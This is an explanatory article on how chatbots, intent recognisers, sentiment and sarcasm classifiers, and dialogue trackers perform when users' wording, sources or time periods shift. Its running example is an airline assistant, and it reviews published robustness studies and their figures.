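- by user group, according to when people first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups
- by place, into nine regions including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo

They then fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5) on each of 27 sets of prompts, making 81 models. Each of the 192 settings pairs one of these training sets with prompts from a later period, another user group or another place. They compared a shifted model, trained on the setting's training set, with a target model that had the same base but was trained on data from the target period, group or place. Both models answered 100 new prompts from the target data, and GPT-4o chose the better reply or declared a tie.

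| Comparison | Settings | MAUVE | BLEU | Shifted model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Across user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Across places | 72 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | – | 0.96 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

(The published rates for losses, wins and ties add up to slightly less than 100%.)

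The paper describes its headline figure, a 73% average loss, as a large drop in performance. This figure is the share of comparisons that the shifted models lost, averaged over all the settings. It does not measure a fall in accuracy, such as the airline's fall from 90% to 77.5%. A loss shows only that GPT-4o rated the other reply higher. Both replies may have been useful, or both may have been poor, so a model could lose 73% of its comparisons without giving a wrong answer. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of their comparisons, so the baseline for losses is not zero. The result across time, 44% lost and 37% won, is therefore a small disadvantage.

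The results across user groups and places are far more lopsided. Every group and region served both as a source of training data and as a target, and the loss rates varied little across settings. Better training data from some groups therefore can't explain the losses, because models trained on that data would have won when tested on the other groups. Increasing model size did not help. Across user groups, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 89% of its comparisons and the 7-billion version lost 88%. However, all three base models date from 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading assistants.

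Topic, language and style vary together in WildChat, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is due to style. In one published example, the prompt from Massachusetts is a request for a comic story about a television series, and the one from Paris is a request, in French, for help with documentation. The French prompt got through a filter that was supposed to keep only English, and a model trained on Parisian prompts would have seen more French. Individual habits may also matter, because some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the target model's training data, but near-copies from the same users could have remained.

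### Does a larger shift do more harm?

Within each type of comparison, models tended to lose more often when the shift was larger. Across time, both shift and losses grew as the gap between training and test lengthened. Across places, California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, below the average of 88%.

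The pattern does not hold between types of shift. User groups differed less than time periods (MAUVE 0.61 against 0.54), yet their models lost twice as often. The Tokyo model had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across time periods, but it lost 77% of its comparisons, compared with 44% for the time-period models.

One possible explanation is that MAUVE doesn't capture whatever makes a new group of users difficult. But Seegmiller and Preum also built the time comparison differently. For prompts from month 7, for example, a shifted model trained on months 0 to 3 is compared with a target model trained on months 0 to 7. About half of the target model's examples come from the same four months as the shifted model's, and only about an eighth come from month 7. In this setting, the shifted 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 53% of the time and won 30%. In the comparisons across user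 groups and places, the target model is trained only on examples from the target group or place, which the shifted model's training data excludes. The time comparison would therefore produce fewer losses for the shifted model even if the shifts were equally harmful.

LENS therefore gives no general rule for converting a MAUVE score into expected harm. Still, if the score on the airline's own traffic falls below the developers' own earlier scores, they have a good reason to label a new batch of live messages.

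In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) tried to establish the link mathematically. Role-playing models are chatbots that speak as a character, such as a historical figure. The researchers fine-tuned 11 language models on about 5,000 dialogues between English-speaking users and characters based on real people, then tested them under three kinds of shift from that data. The user shift introduced users with German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds, the character shift introduced fictional characters, and the dialogue shift made conversations longer or changed a word in the last question. Three language models judged the replies against reference answers, and scores generally fell further as the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the training data grew.

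Their own metric uses mutual information, which measures how much an input reveals about the reply that follows it. The metric compares the mutual information for the model's replies with that for the reference replies, and then takes the fall in this difference from familiar to shifted data. They derive an upper limit on the fall:

√(2/3) · H · (√D_user + √D_character + √D_dialogue) + 8Δ^(1/4)

Each D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of one part of the input. H is the largest combined uncertainty of the reference and model replies for any input, and Δ limits how far the distributions of model replies differ from those of the reference replies. The derivation assumes that the right reply to an input stays the same, so it excludes meaning shifts. It also leaves out changes in which users, characters and dialogues occur together, and the researchers acknowledge that the derived limit is not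 very tight.

They conclude that user shift carries the greatest risk. The calculated limits for a model based on Qwen3-4B support this, but the gaps are small: 0.112 to 0.115 for user shift, about 0.108 to 0.109 for character shift and about 0.101 for dialogue shift. Across the models tested, the correlation between the limit and the estimated fall was 0.63 under user shift and about 0.45 under the other two.

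The user shift also changed much more than style, because a language model wrote the personas and dialogues in the new languages and changed their cultural details. As a result, the dialogue part of the input diverged more under user shift (0.36 to 0.41) than under the shift designed to alter dialogues (0.25). The study supports the view that new kinds of users can be harder for a model than new characters, but it cannot show how an English speaker's terse or indirect wording would affect a model. Of the repair methods, only reinforcement learning reduced the calculated risk fairly consistently. Adding generated dialogues to the training data gave mixed results.

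### How users' wording changes

If training messages come from a different setting, they can differ from users' messages as soon as a system goes live. Zhu and colleagues applied their placeholder method to requests between people on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, and to requests to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT requests devoted less of their text to the wording around the task, and that wording was less varied. The difference remained when the researchers excluded bare commands and compared only conversational requests. *Mind the Gap* found that people also write less politely to chatbots than to human agents. An airline that trains its recogniser on old conversations with staff should therefore expect live messages to differ from the first day. Simulated passengers can't replace a live sample either, because *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were always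 polite, while real users varied in politeness.

Wording also changes as people gain experience. Zhu and colleagues followed 2,092 people who used the service for more than two weeks and started at least ten conversations. Their first requests were mostly short and gave little detail, but by the twentieth conversation they were supplying more background and combining several requests. Because the study followed the same people, an influx of new users cannot explain the change. Each person's consecutive requests also tended to become more alike over time, a trend that was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the order of that person's requests.

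The service may affect how people write. Phrasing across all users became less varied after a new version of GPT-4 was released, even in messages to an older model that had not changed. A comparison made in the launch month can therefore go out of date even if the customers stay the same, so the airline would benefit from repeating it after major updates.

The assistant's replies can also influence what the user writes next. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat conversations in eight languages. The score for a feature such as negation is the probability that a speaker uses the feature right after the other party does, minus the speaker's overall probability of using it. A user who negates in 30% of messages overall, but in 38% of those that follow a ChatGPT reply containing negation, would score 0.08.

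Users' adaptation to ChatGPT in their use of English function words (pronouns, articles, prepositions and the like) averaged 0.035, within the range of 0.020 to 0.036 that Blevins found in conversations between people. ChatGPT's adaptation to users averaged 0.068, about twice as much. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer assistants may behave differently.

The scores did not consistently rise or fall during a conversation. But Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that users' personal pronouns became more like GPT-4o's as conversations went on. Blevins suggests that different methods may explain the disagreement, because steady adaptation at every turn can still add up to growing similarity.

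A chatbot's style may have only a weak influence on how users write in short exchanges about a task, which are closer to what an airline handles. *Mind the Style* (2026) varied a chatbot's style while people completed a navigation task and found no clear effect on the length or overall style of their messages. Making the airline's assistant more polite is therefore unlikely to make terse passengers write like the training examples.

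## Testing sentiment classifiers on unfamiliar language

LENS records which of two replies a judge preferred, but not how many messages a model misunderstood. It is easier to count the errors of sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or, in some systems, neutral. An airline might use one to send angry passengers to a human agent sooner. Researchers have labelled the sentiment of film reviews, product reviews, tweets and many other texts, so they can train a classifier on one kind of text and test it on another.

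### How to build a cross-source test

The test needs three scores. Suppose the airline has labelled reviews and wants to know how well a classifier trained on them will handle chat messages.

1. The source score: train on reviews, test on other reviews.
2. The transfer score: test the same classifier on chat messages, using the same labels.
3. The target score: train a classifier of the same type on chat messages and test it on the messages from step 2, which must not appear in its training data.

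If the source score is 90% and the transfer score is 75%, the classifier has lost 15 points. It may have failed to generalise, or chat messages may simply be harder, perhaps because they are short and ambiguous. The target score separates the two explanations:

source − transfer = (source − target) + (target − transfer)

If the target score is 77%, the difference in difficulty accounts for 13 points of the 15-point drop and failure to generalise for only 2. If the target score is 90%, the whole drop is failure to generalise. If it is higher than the source score, the failure is larger than the visible drop.

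The comparison is fair only if both training sets are reasonably large. A classifier trained on 200 chat messages would do badly and make chat look harder than it is. Developers also shouldn't adjust the classifier after seeing its errors on the target data. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) applied classifiers trained on film reviews or tweets to 20,000 Amazon reviews. To guard against such adjustments, it joined the correct labels to the predictions only after the predictions were final.

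### From one kind of review to another

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares older models with BERT, RoBERTa and other pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One test used SST-2, a set of short extracts from professional critics' film reviews, and IMDb, a set of full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The researchers trained models on each set and tested them on both. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

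| Model | SST-2 to IMDb | Trained and tested on IMDb | IMDb to SST-2 | Trained and tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 |
| BERT Base | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| RoBERTa | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 |

A bag-of-words model ignores word order, and an LSTM is an older network that reads a text one word at a time.

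The bag-of-words model trained on IMDb scored 85.9% on IMDb and 78.3% on SST-2, but a model of the same type trained on SST-2 reached only 80.6%, so most of the fall was due to SST-2's difficulty. RoBERTa trained on IMDb fell by about 3 points on SST-2, which understates the effect of the unfamiliar data, because RoBERTa trained on SST-2 scored 95.6%, or 4.6 points more than the IMDb-trained version. SST-2 was harder than IMDb for the bag-of-words model but easier for RoBERTa, so a dataset's difficulty depends on the model.

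Pretrained models still did far better than the LSTM, which scored nearly 24 points below an LSTM trained on SST-2. BERT Large made slightly fewer errors than the smaller BERT Base on the unfamiliar reviews, but it fell at least as far short of its target score. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining data explains part of its advantage.

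Smaller changes in subject matter had little effect. On Yelp reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, training RoBERTa on one cuisine and testing it on another changed its accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.4 points. BERT Base predicted Amazon star ratings adequately when moved between men's, women's and baby clothing, but poorly when moved from baby clothing to music. All of these models are now obsolete as general-purpose systems, though firms still use small classifiers like them because they are cheap to run.

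### A harder benchmark

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that tests pairing SST-2 with IMDb are too easy because both datasets contain film reviews. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks. For each, they chose a large, varied training set, then looked for test sets from other sources that had little in common with it and caused a large drop in performance.

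The training set for sentiment consists of Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. The test sets are tweets from SemEval, film reviews from SST and difficult sentences from DynaSent. Every text is labelled positive, negative or neutral. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a 2019 model, on the Amazon reviews. They also prompted larger language models to do the task without giving them any examples.

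| Tested on | T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | LLaMA-7B, prompted | GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90.9 | 75.7 | 85.6 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 54.1 | 74.5 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 37.6 | 68.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 46.4 | 77.0 |

The fine-tuned model, T5-large, did best on familiar reviews, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best on everything else. LLaMA-7B did worse than T5-large on tweets and film reviews, so prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it did not by itself ensure better results on unfamiliar text. Yuan and colleagues add that the prompted models may have seen the test sets during pretraining, in which case part of their lead comes from memorization.

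These drops are larger than a developer should typically expect, because the researchers selected test sets that produced large drops. The same T5-large scored 89.3% on Yelp reviews, which they left out of the benchmark, even though Yelp was less similar to Amazon than DynaSent was by their embedding measure. Similarity between datasets predicted harm no better here than it did in LENS.

BOSS also lacks a target score. This matters most for DynaSent, because crowdworkers wrote part of it to fool a sentiment model (*DynaSent*, 2020). Beno (2025) provides a rough substitute in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*. He fine-tuned ELECTRA Large, an encoder with only 335 million parameters, on a mixture of DynaSent and film reviews. It reached a macro F1 of 86 on DynaSent's naturally occurring sentences and 77 on those written to fool a model. These scores are at least 30 points above T5-large's, a gap too wide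 to be explained by the different metrics and test sets. So although DynaSent is hard, most of T5-large's loss on it came from a failure to generalise.

The labels may explain some of that failure. Yuan and colleagues treated Amazon reviews with one, three and five stars as negative, neutral and positive. A three-star review often mixes praise with complaint, while a neutral tweet may contain no opinion at all. Training on such reviews gives a classifier little basis for labeling a plain statement of fact, such as "cancel. 6 June", as neutral.

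Across models of different sizes and amounts of training, those that scored higher on Amazon also scored higher on the other three sets, though the gain there was smaller. D'Amour and colleagues found weak correlations, but their models were trained in nearly the same way and differed by only about a point on ordinary data. Accuracy on ordinary data can therefore help to identify poor classifiers, but it is a bad way to choose between two good ones.

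### Current models and the value of target data

Beno's results suggest that training on similar data still helps larger models. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored 81 on DynaSent's natural sentences and 80 on its other sentences. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 90 and 87 after fine-tuning on the mixture. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), fine-tuned Turkish versions of BERT did better than prompted language models at classifying Turkish texts into three sentiment categories.

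The fullest comparison involving 2026 models is *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026), which uses ten sets of social-media texts in five languages, with the labels joy, sadness, anger and fear. The researchers fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on individual datasets and tested each fine-tuned model on its own dataset and on the others. They compared these models with five systems that had not been trained on the datasets, including the language model GPT-6 Luna and several "decision models", which return a probability for each answer on a list.

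The three best untrained systems, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point of macro F1 below an encoder trained on the target dataset and 8 to 15 points above encoders trained on a different one. Training on a different dataset therefore lowered the encoders' scores by roughly 9 to 16 points. Every comparison used the same test texts, so a harder test set can't explain the drop.

Each approach won on some datasets, by up to 22 points, and the test sets were too small to rule out an average disadvantage of 4 or 5 points for the untrained systems. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest dataset. An airline with few labelled messages would do better to prompt a strong current model than to reuse a classifier trained on tweets collected elsewhere. If it has tens of thousands of its own labelled messages, it should test both prompting and fine-tuning.

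Emotion datasets also follow different annotation guidelines, and an encoder trained on the target data learns these along with the language. The untrained systems came close to matching it without seeing examples of how annotators applied the guidelines, which suggests that each dataset's guidelines mattered less on average than unfamiliar language did. This inference isn't conclusive, because GPT-6 Luna is also far more capable than the encoders.

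Piccolo and colleagues discarded texts with more than one of the four emotions and also dropped neutral texts from GoEmotions. Many messages to an airline express no strong emotion, so the scores do not measure how often a system would mistake a terse message for an angry one.

### Sarcasm detectors on new kinds of sarcasm

Sarcasm is the main meaning shift for sentiment, and it adds to λ, the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that adding more phrasings to the training data cannot reduce. Many researchers have built separate sarcasm detectors. They trained most of the early ones on Twitter, where users labelled their own sarcastic posts with "#sarcasm". In *#SarcasmDetection is soooo general!*, Parde and Nielsen (2018) warned that such detectors may not work outside Twitter.

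In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) tested sarcasm detection on four datasets: scenes from television comedies, posts from online debates, tweets and a new collection of replies. For the new collection, volunteers imagined talking to a friend or colleague, typed what they would say and rated how sarcastic they had been. Several other people then rated each reply. The table gives BERT's F-scores, which account for both missed sarcasm and false alarms.

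| Trained on | Replies, writers' labels | Replies, observers' labels | TV scenes | Debate posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, writers' labels | 0.67 | – | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Replies, observers' labels | – | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TV scenes | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debate posts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Tweets | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

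Half of the texts in each set were sarcastic, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Ten of the 18 transfer scores are below that.

Each column compares transfer scores with the score of a detector trained on the target data. The detector trained on tweets scored 0.59 on debate posts, 0.18 below the detector trained on debate posts, even though it scored no higher on tweets. The debate detector dropped from 0.77 on debate posts to 0.45 on tweets. More than half of that drop is because tweets are harder to classify, since even the detector trained on them scored only 0.59.

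Jang and Frassinelli attribute the failures to differences in the sarcasm itself. Sarcastic debate posts contained many angry words and swearwords, while the replies to Steve were friendlier and often included words of agreement or phrases such as "oh my god". A detector that has learned to associate sarcasm with hostility will have trouble with "Great, another three-hour wait", which has no hostile words.

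RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later related model, gave similar results when trained on the replies or the debate posts. When trained on the TV scenes or tweets, they scored only 0.41 to 0.44 on the same kind of text. They had not learned the original task, so their poor transfer to other kinds of text is not informative.

Tests of newer models are inconclusive. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), fine-tuning clearly improved on prompting, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did best, but the study used a single dataset, so its results may not carry over to others. Piccolo and colleagues describe Emo-Jev, a 2026 test covering sarcasm, sentiment, emotion and humour. The best language model averaged a macro F1 of 0.673 across all four tasks, so that score cannot be compared with those in the table.

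### Disagreement about what counts as sarcasm

Poor transfer could also arise because annotators define sarcasm differently. Observers may miss sarcasm the writer intended, or see it where none was meant. *iSarcasm* (2019) reports that existing detectors did poorly on 4,484 tweets labeled by their own authors. Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier work in which F-scores fell from 0.75 on observers' labels to 0.33 on authors' labels. The texts also differed, however, so the labels alone may not explain the drop.

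The replies to Steve allow a cleaner comparison of observers' and writers' labels because both sets cover the same collection. Detectors trained and tested on observers' labels scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher than those trained and tested on writers' labels. Writers' intentions are harder to predict, but the difference is small compared with most of the transfer losses.

The benefit of training on writers' labels did not extend to the tweets, even though the tweets carry the labels of the people who wrote them. In all six comparisons (three models, each with and without the description of the situation), the detector trained on observers' labels did at least as well on the tweets as the one trained on writers' labels. This suggests that mismatched labels were not the main problem.

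BERT trained on all the datasets together averaged 0.71. Jang and Frassinelli regard this as no improvement, because it is below the scores on the two easiest datasets. But separate detectors for the replies (with observers' labels), TV scenes, debates and tweets average 0.67 on their own data. The single detector apparently performed about as well across all four as the separate detectors did, which would be unlikely if the datasets gave similar texts contradictory labels. This is only suggestive, because the detector may have identified each text's source and applied that source's definition.

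Different definitions therefore seem to explain a small part of the transfer loss. A direct test would be to train a classifier on writers' labels and score its predictions against observers' labels for the same replies, but those cells are empty in the published matrix. Disagreement among annotators probably lowers the target scores more than the differing definitions do. Agreement was low for most of the TV scenes, moderate for the replies and high for the debate posts, and BERT's target scores rise in the same order. The debate set is also by far the largest, which may explain some of the rise.

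### Earlier turns, dialect and time

An airline passenger who writes "Fine" may be satisfied or giving up after a third refusal. Annotators and classifiers both need the earlier turns to label such a message. Jang and Frassinelli tried giving detectors a description of the situation or the preceding lines of dialogue along with the text. This raised F-scores on familiar data by at most about 0.03 and made no consistent difference to how well the detectors worked on unfamiliar data.

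Context may still matter. The researchers simply joined it to the reply and trained for two passes over the data, and they caution that another method might give different results. For the TV scenes, the missing clue was often in an actor's voice or an earlier episode.

There is less evidence on dialect, and none of the tests above separates texts by it. Li and colleagues cite a study that found toxicity classifiers were least accurate on harmless comments from Black people. But toxicity is a different label from sentiment, and comparing groups of people does not separate the effect of dialect from that of topic. A better test would compare a general classifier with one trained on a dialect, using messages in that dialect labeled by its speakers. If outsiders labeled the messages, their misreadings would be counted as correct answers.

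Yuan and colleagues point out that only texts written after a large language model's pretraining data ends are certain to be new to it. A test over time uses the same three scores as any other cross-source test, with old messages as the source and recent ones as the target. It also needs a check on the labels, because annotators change over time as well as passengers. The airline can ask its current annotators to relabel a sample of the old messages without seeing the original labels. If they often disagree with those labels, some of the apparent change in language is a change in labelling.

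### From reviews to conversations

Reviews are popular for this research partly because the writer's star rating serves as a label, so nobody has to add one. They are a reasonable test of whether a classifier can handle new vocabulary, new topics and, to some extent, a change from professional to amateur writing. Success on reviews is weak evidence that a classifier can handle chat. The Amazon reviews in BOSS's training set average 72 words and the Yelp reviews about 130, while the replies to Steve average 11. Reviewers have to explain what happened because they are writing for strangers, but a passenger chatting with an airline can leave most of that out because the airline was involved.

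Tweets and the SST extracts are closer to chat in length, but a review or an isolated tweet can't test whether a system uses the previous turn to interpret a word such as "Fine". The airline can measure how often this matters by having one group of annotators label a few hundred of its own messages alone and another group label the same messages with the preceding conversation. On messages where the two groups disagree with each other more than annotators within each group do, a classifier that reads single messages will fail, however well it scores on reviews.

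Sentiment labels also leave out what the passenger wants done. "Cancel. 6 June" and "I'm only telling you so it's on record" may both be correctly labelled neutral, but that label doesn't distinguish a request to cancel a booking from a request to record what the passenger said.

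## Testing whether a change of wording changes the answer

A classifier may do worse on tweets than on reviews because tweets differ in style, topic or length. A paired rewrite isolates style: the tester rewrites a message in a different style, keeps the content the same, and runs the system on both versions. If the airline's recogniser labels "Could you cancel my flight on 6 June, please?" as a cancellation and "cancel. 6 June" as a change of date, the wording must have caused the difference.

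### What to count

The test has five steps:

1. Choose messages and record the correct answer to each.
2. Rewrite every message in another style without adding or removing content.
3. Ask people who have not seen the originals what the correct answer to each rewrite is, and drop any pair whose two answers differ.
4. Run the system on both versions.
5. Count the answers that changed, as well as the accuracy on each version.

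An intent recogniser returns a label, which is easy to compare across wordings. A dialogue state tracker, the component that records what the user has asked for so far, returns a set of values such as a date and a destination. An assistant returns free text, and two differently worded replies may give the same advice, so the tester has to compare the actions the assistant takes or the recommendations it makes.

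Here are ten invented pairs for the airline's recogniser, with its wrong answers in bold.

| Polite version | Terse version | Correct intent | Answer to polite | Answer to terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you cancel my booking, please?" | "cancel booking" | cancel | cancel | cancel |
| "Could you cancel my flight on 6 June, please?" | "cancel. 6 June" | cancel | cancel | **change date** |
| "I would like to fly on 9 June instead, please" | "9 June instead" | change date | change date | change date |
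| "I would like to move my flight to Monday, please" | "move to Monday" | change date | **cancel** | change date |
| "I would like a window seat, please" | "window seat" | seat | **cancel** | seat |
| "I would like to complain about my lost bag" | "bag lost. complaint" | complaint | complaint | complaint |
| "Thank you very much for your help" | "thanks" | thanks | thanks | thanks |
| "Could I have a refund for the delay, please?" | "refund for delay" | refund | refund | **complaint** |
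| "Could you tell me my baggage allowance, please?" | "baggage allowance?" | baggage | baggage | baggage |
| "Could you send me my receipt, please?" | "receipt" | receipt | receipt | receipt |

Terse wording changed four of the ten answers, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Accuracy is therefore 80% in both styles, and a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that terseness does no harm. The two gains do not help the passenger whose request to cancel was treated as a request for a new travel date.

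The system answers only six pairs correctly in both versions. This number cannot be calculated from the two accuracies alone. If a system scores a on one version and b on the other, the share of pairs it gets right in both can be anywhere from a + b − 1 to the smaller of a and b, which here is 60% to 80%.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on two runs. Suppose an assistant's answers differ in 6% of cases between two runs on the original messages, and in 10% of cases between the originals and the rewrites. Then the change of wording accounts for only about 4 of those 10 percentage points.

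The tester also needs some rewrites that should change the answer, such as replacing 6 June with 9 June, to check that the system responds to content. Without them, a recogniser that labelled every message "cancel" would pass the test because its answer would never change.

### Booking requests, typed and spoken

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, automated the rewriting with a toolkit called LAUG. They applied it to two collections of conversations in which users ask for things such as trains and restaurants. The models had to recognise the dialogue acts in a user's message, including details such as the destination. LAUG alters messages in four ways:

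- **Word changes.** The program swaps, inserts or deletes words, or replaces them with synonyms, leaving details such as place names alone. It also makes some rewrites that should change the answer, such as replacing Cambridge with Liverpool.
- **Paraphrase.** A language model receives the dialogue acts and writes a new sentence to express them. A filter removes sentences that lose or add information.
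- **Speech recognition.** One program reads the message aloud and another transcribes it, which turns "leicester" into "lester" and "for 3 people" into "free people".
- **Disfluency.** The program adds pauses, repetitions, false starts and corrections, using their frequency in recorded human conversations.

The table gives F1 scores on MultiWOZ, the larger collection, for models trained on the original messages.

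| Model | Original | Word changes | Paraphrase | Speech recognition | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.3 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 78.0 | 83.7 |
| BERT | 93.4 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 86.0 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.3 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 | 87.2 |
| CopyNet | 91.0 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| GPT-2 | 91.5 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 | 84.3 |

MILU and CopyNet were not pretrained, and ToD-BERT is a BERT model further pretrained on task-oriented conversations. All five models are now obsolete as general-purpose systems, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

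Paraphrasing changed about 74% of the words but lowered the models' scores by only 3 to 5 points. Simulated speech recognition changed about 15% of the words and lowered scores by 11 to 20 points, because it often damaged the details the models had to extract. When "for 3 people" becomes "free people", for example, the transcript loses the number as well as changing in style.

Corrections such as "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" caused most of the harm from disfluency, because the models had trouble identifying which of two cities the speaker wanted. When Liu and colleagues left out the corrections, BERT's score on the disfluent messages rose from 86.0 to 91.1. Leaving out pauses such as "um" raised it by only 2 points, and the repetitions did no harm.

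To compare the rewrites with real speech, Liu and colleagues took 120 combinations of dialogue acts from the test data and asked people to express each in two ways, speaking as they normally would. Speech-recognition software transcribed the 240 recordings. BERT scored 65.2 on the transcripts, 28 points lower than on the original messages. The four kinds of rewrite had lowered its score by an average of 6.5 points. The researchers attribute the larger drop to real messages combining several problems. Of the 48 errors they examined, 21 involved varied language, 14 involved features of speech and 12 involved noise. A quarter of the errors involved more than one problem.

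The results with real users also depend on more than wording. Real voices may have caused more transcription errors than a synthetic one, and 14 of the 48 errors were unrelated to any of these problems. But the test shows that a small drop on automatic rewrites doesn't guarantee a small drop with users.

### Right on both versions

LAUG's scores are averages, which can hide changed answers. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, addressed this in CheckDST, a set of tests for dialogue state trackers. The usual measure for trackers is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every recorded value is correct. CheckDST adds a consistency score, which counts a turn only if the tracker is right on both versions:

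consistency = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · c′ᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the tracker is right on the original version of turn i and 0 otherwise, c′ᵢ is defined the same way for the rewrite, and n is the number of pairs. The airline's recogniser would score 60% on the ten pairs above.

Cho and colleagues reused LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies and added a test with scrambled names, in which Cambridge became "mbadgceir". They compared copying trackers, which mark where a value begins and ends in the conversation and copy it, with generating trackers, which write out the whole record as text, one piece at a time.

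| Tracker | Kind | Ordinary accuracy | Consistency, paraphrase | Consistency, disfluency | Consistency, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Copying | 62.3 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 16.5 |
| ConvBERT-DG | Copying | 62.0 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 16.2 |
| BART-DST | Generating | 52.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 9.8 |
| SOLOIST | Generating | 54.8 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 10.7 |
| MUPPET-DST | Generating | 54.9 | 45.4 | 39.1 | 7.8 |

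Dividing consistency by ordinary accuracy gives the share of correct turns that stay correct after a paraphrase. This share was about 58% for the copying trackers and 81% to 83% for the generating trackers. The copying trackers had higher ordinary accuracy, so choosing a tracker by that measure would have meant choosing the kind that handled new wording worse.

The order reversed for scrambled names. A tracker that copies can reproduce an unfamiliar name, whereas one that generates text may garble it or leave it out. Cho and colleagues caution that the copying trackers also had an unfair advantage, because their software included a list of corrections for typing errors in the training data.

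LAUG's results on new wording are mixed. On the MultiWOZ paraphrases, the two generative models, CopyNet and GPT-2, lost 3.3 to 3.6 points and the three classifiers lost 4.1 to 4.9, which is consistent with CheckDST's results. On the smaller collection, the generative models lost more. Over all four kinds of rewrite, Liu and colleagues judged the classifiers more robust, although BERT's average drop on MultiWOZ was less than half a point smaller than GPT-2's. The two studies used different models, measures and tasks. LAUG's models interpreted one message, while a tracker keeps a record of the whole conversation. Neither study supports a general preference for one design.

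CheckDST also showed that longer training can make a tracker less consistent. Cho and colleagues tested copies of each tracker saved at different points in training. Ordinary accuracy kept rising after the first two passes through the data, while the consistency scores levelled off or fell. Developers usually keep the copy with the best ordinary accuracy, so they may discard a copy that handles unfamiliar wording better.

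### Medical advice

Researchers have since used paired rewrites to test language models. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages to see whether the models would give different advice. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

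Two of the nine rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender. In two others, the smaller Llama 3 made the message sound uncertain ("I think I've developed a rash") or colourful ("Oh god, I've developed a rash"). The remaining five used simple rules to add exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or to put the whole text in capitals or lower case.

Each model answered every message three times. The smaller Llama 3 then extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or be given a test or other medical resource. The researchers compared how often these recommendations changed after a rewrite with how often they changed between repeated runs on the original message. The table gives the difference in percentage points for advice about managing at home, averaged over the models.

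| Rewrite | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Less care, against clinicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Advice about visits and tests changed less, by at most 7 points. Some patients wrongly lost care, but Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy stayed level, so other answers must have improved. With extra spaces inserted, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

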